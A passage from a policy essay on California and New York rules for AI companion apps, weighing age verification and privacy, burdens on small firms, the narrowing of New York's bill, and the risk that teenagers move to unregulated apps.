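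Congress could also override the states. President Trump has warned them not to regulate AI, so a firm can't be sure that the state rules it designs for will last. Most of the protections make sense even without a law, though, and a firm that drops its crisis protocol when the law no longer requires it would still face lawsuits over the consequences.

### Age checks and privacy

To protect minors, companies have to find out which users are minors, and this affects adults too. The Business Council of New York State objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version of New York's bill would in effect require age checks for all users. People have good reasons not to link their identity to a companion app they tell secrets to.

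Both states have reduced this problem without removing it. *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* (LaCasse) reports that New York requires firms to offer at least one method that doesn't rely on government identification, and to delete age data after the check. California has mostly chosen privacy over reliability. Its signal gives the firm only a user's age bracket, but under the 2025 law that created it, the signal depends on the age someone entered when setting up the device, so a child who set up their own phone may have lied.

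### Small firms and lost benefits

Compliance costs more per user at a small firm, and rules written with OpenAI's help may suit OpenAI. It is reasonable to exempt smaller firms from audits for a few years, as California does, but not from the protections themselves, because a suicidal user is in the same danger whatever the firm earns. Regulators could help small firms more by providing a shared crisis service and a free set of tests than by exempting them.

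The Business Council also warned that poorer students would suffer if firms withdrew AI tools that substitute for private tutors. This was a fair criticism of the original bill, which covered almost any chatbot that gives ongoing, adaptive answers and banned the word "I". Legislators later narrowed the bill to AI companions, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild. A tutoring tool that isn't designed to act like a friend should have little trouble complying, but a general assistant that students use for both tutoring and companionship may have to become more formal with minors.

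### Users who move to unregulated apps

Strict rules may drive some users to apps that don't follow them. Suppose that before a law, companions seriously harm 6 users in 10,000. Afterwards, regulated apps harm 2 in 10,000, but the unregulated apps that some users switch to harm 10. If a quarter of users switch, the average falls to 4. If half switch, it returns to 6, and if more than half switch, the law increases serious harm. These figures are invented, and no state seems to have a plan to measure the real ones. California and New York could survey teenagers about which apps they use, both before and after their laws take effect.

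Teenagers are more likely to switch if the legal product is dull or the change is sudden, which is a reason to phase in restrictions for existing users. Regulators can also make the worst apps harder to find. A court order against a small firm abroad may achieve nothing, but Apple and Google can remove its app from their stores within a day. Teenagers could still use a companion on a website, so a parent or a school may still be the first to notice.
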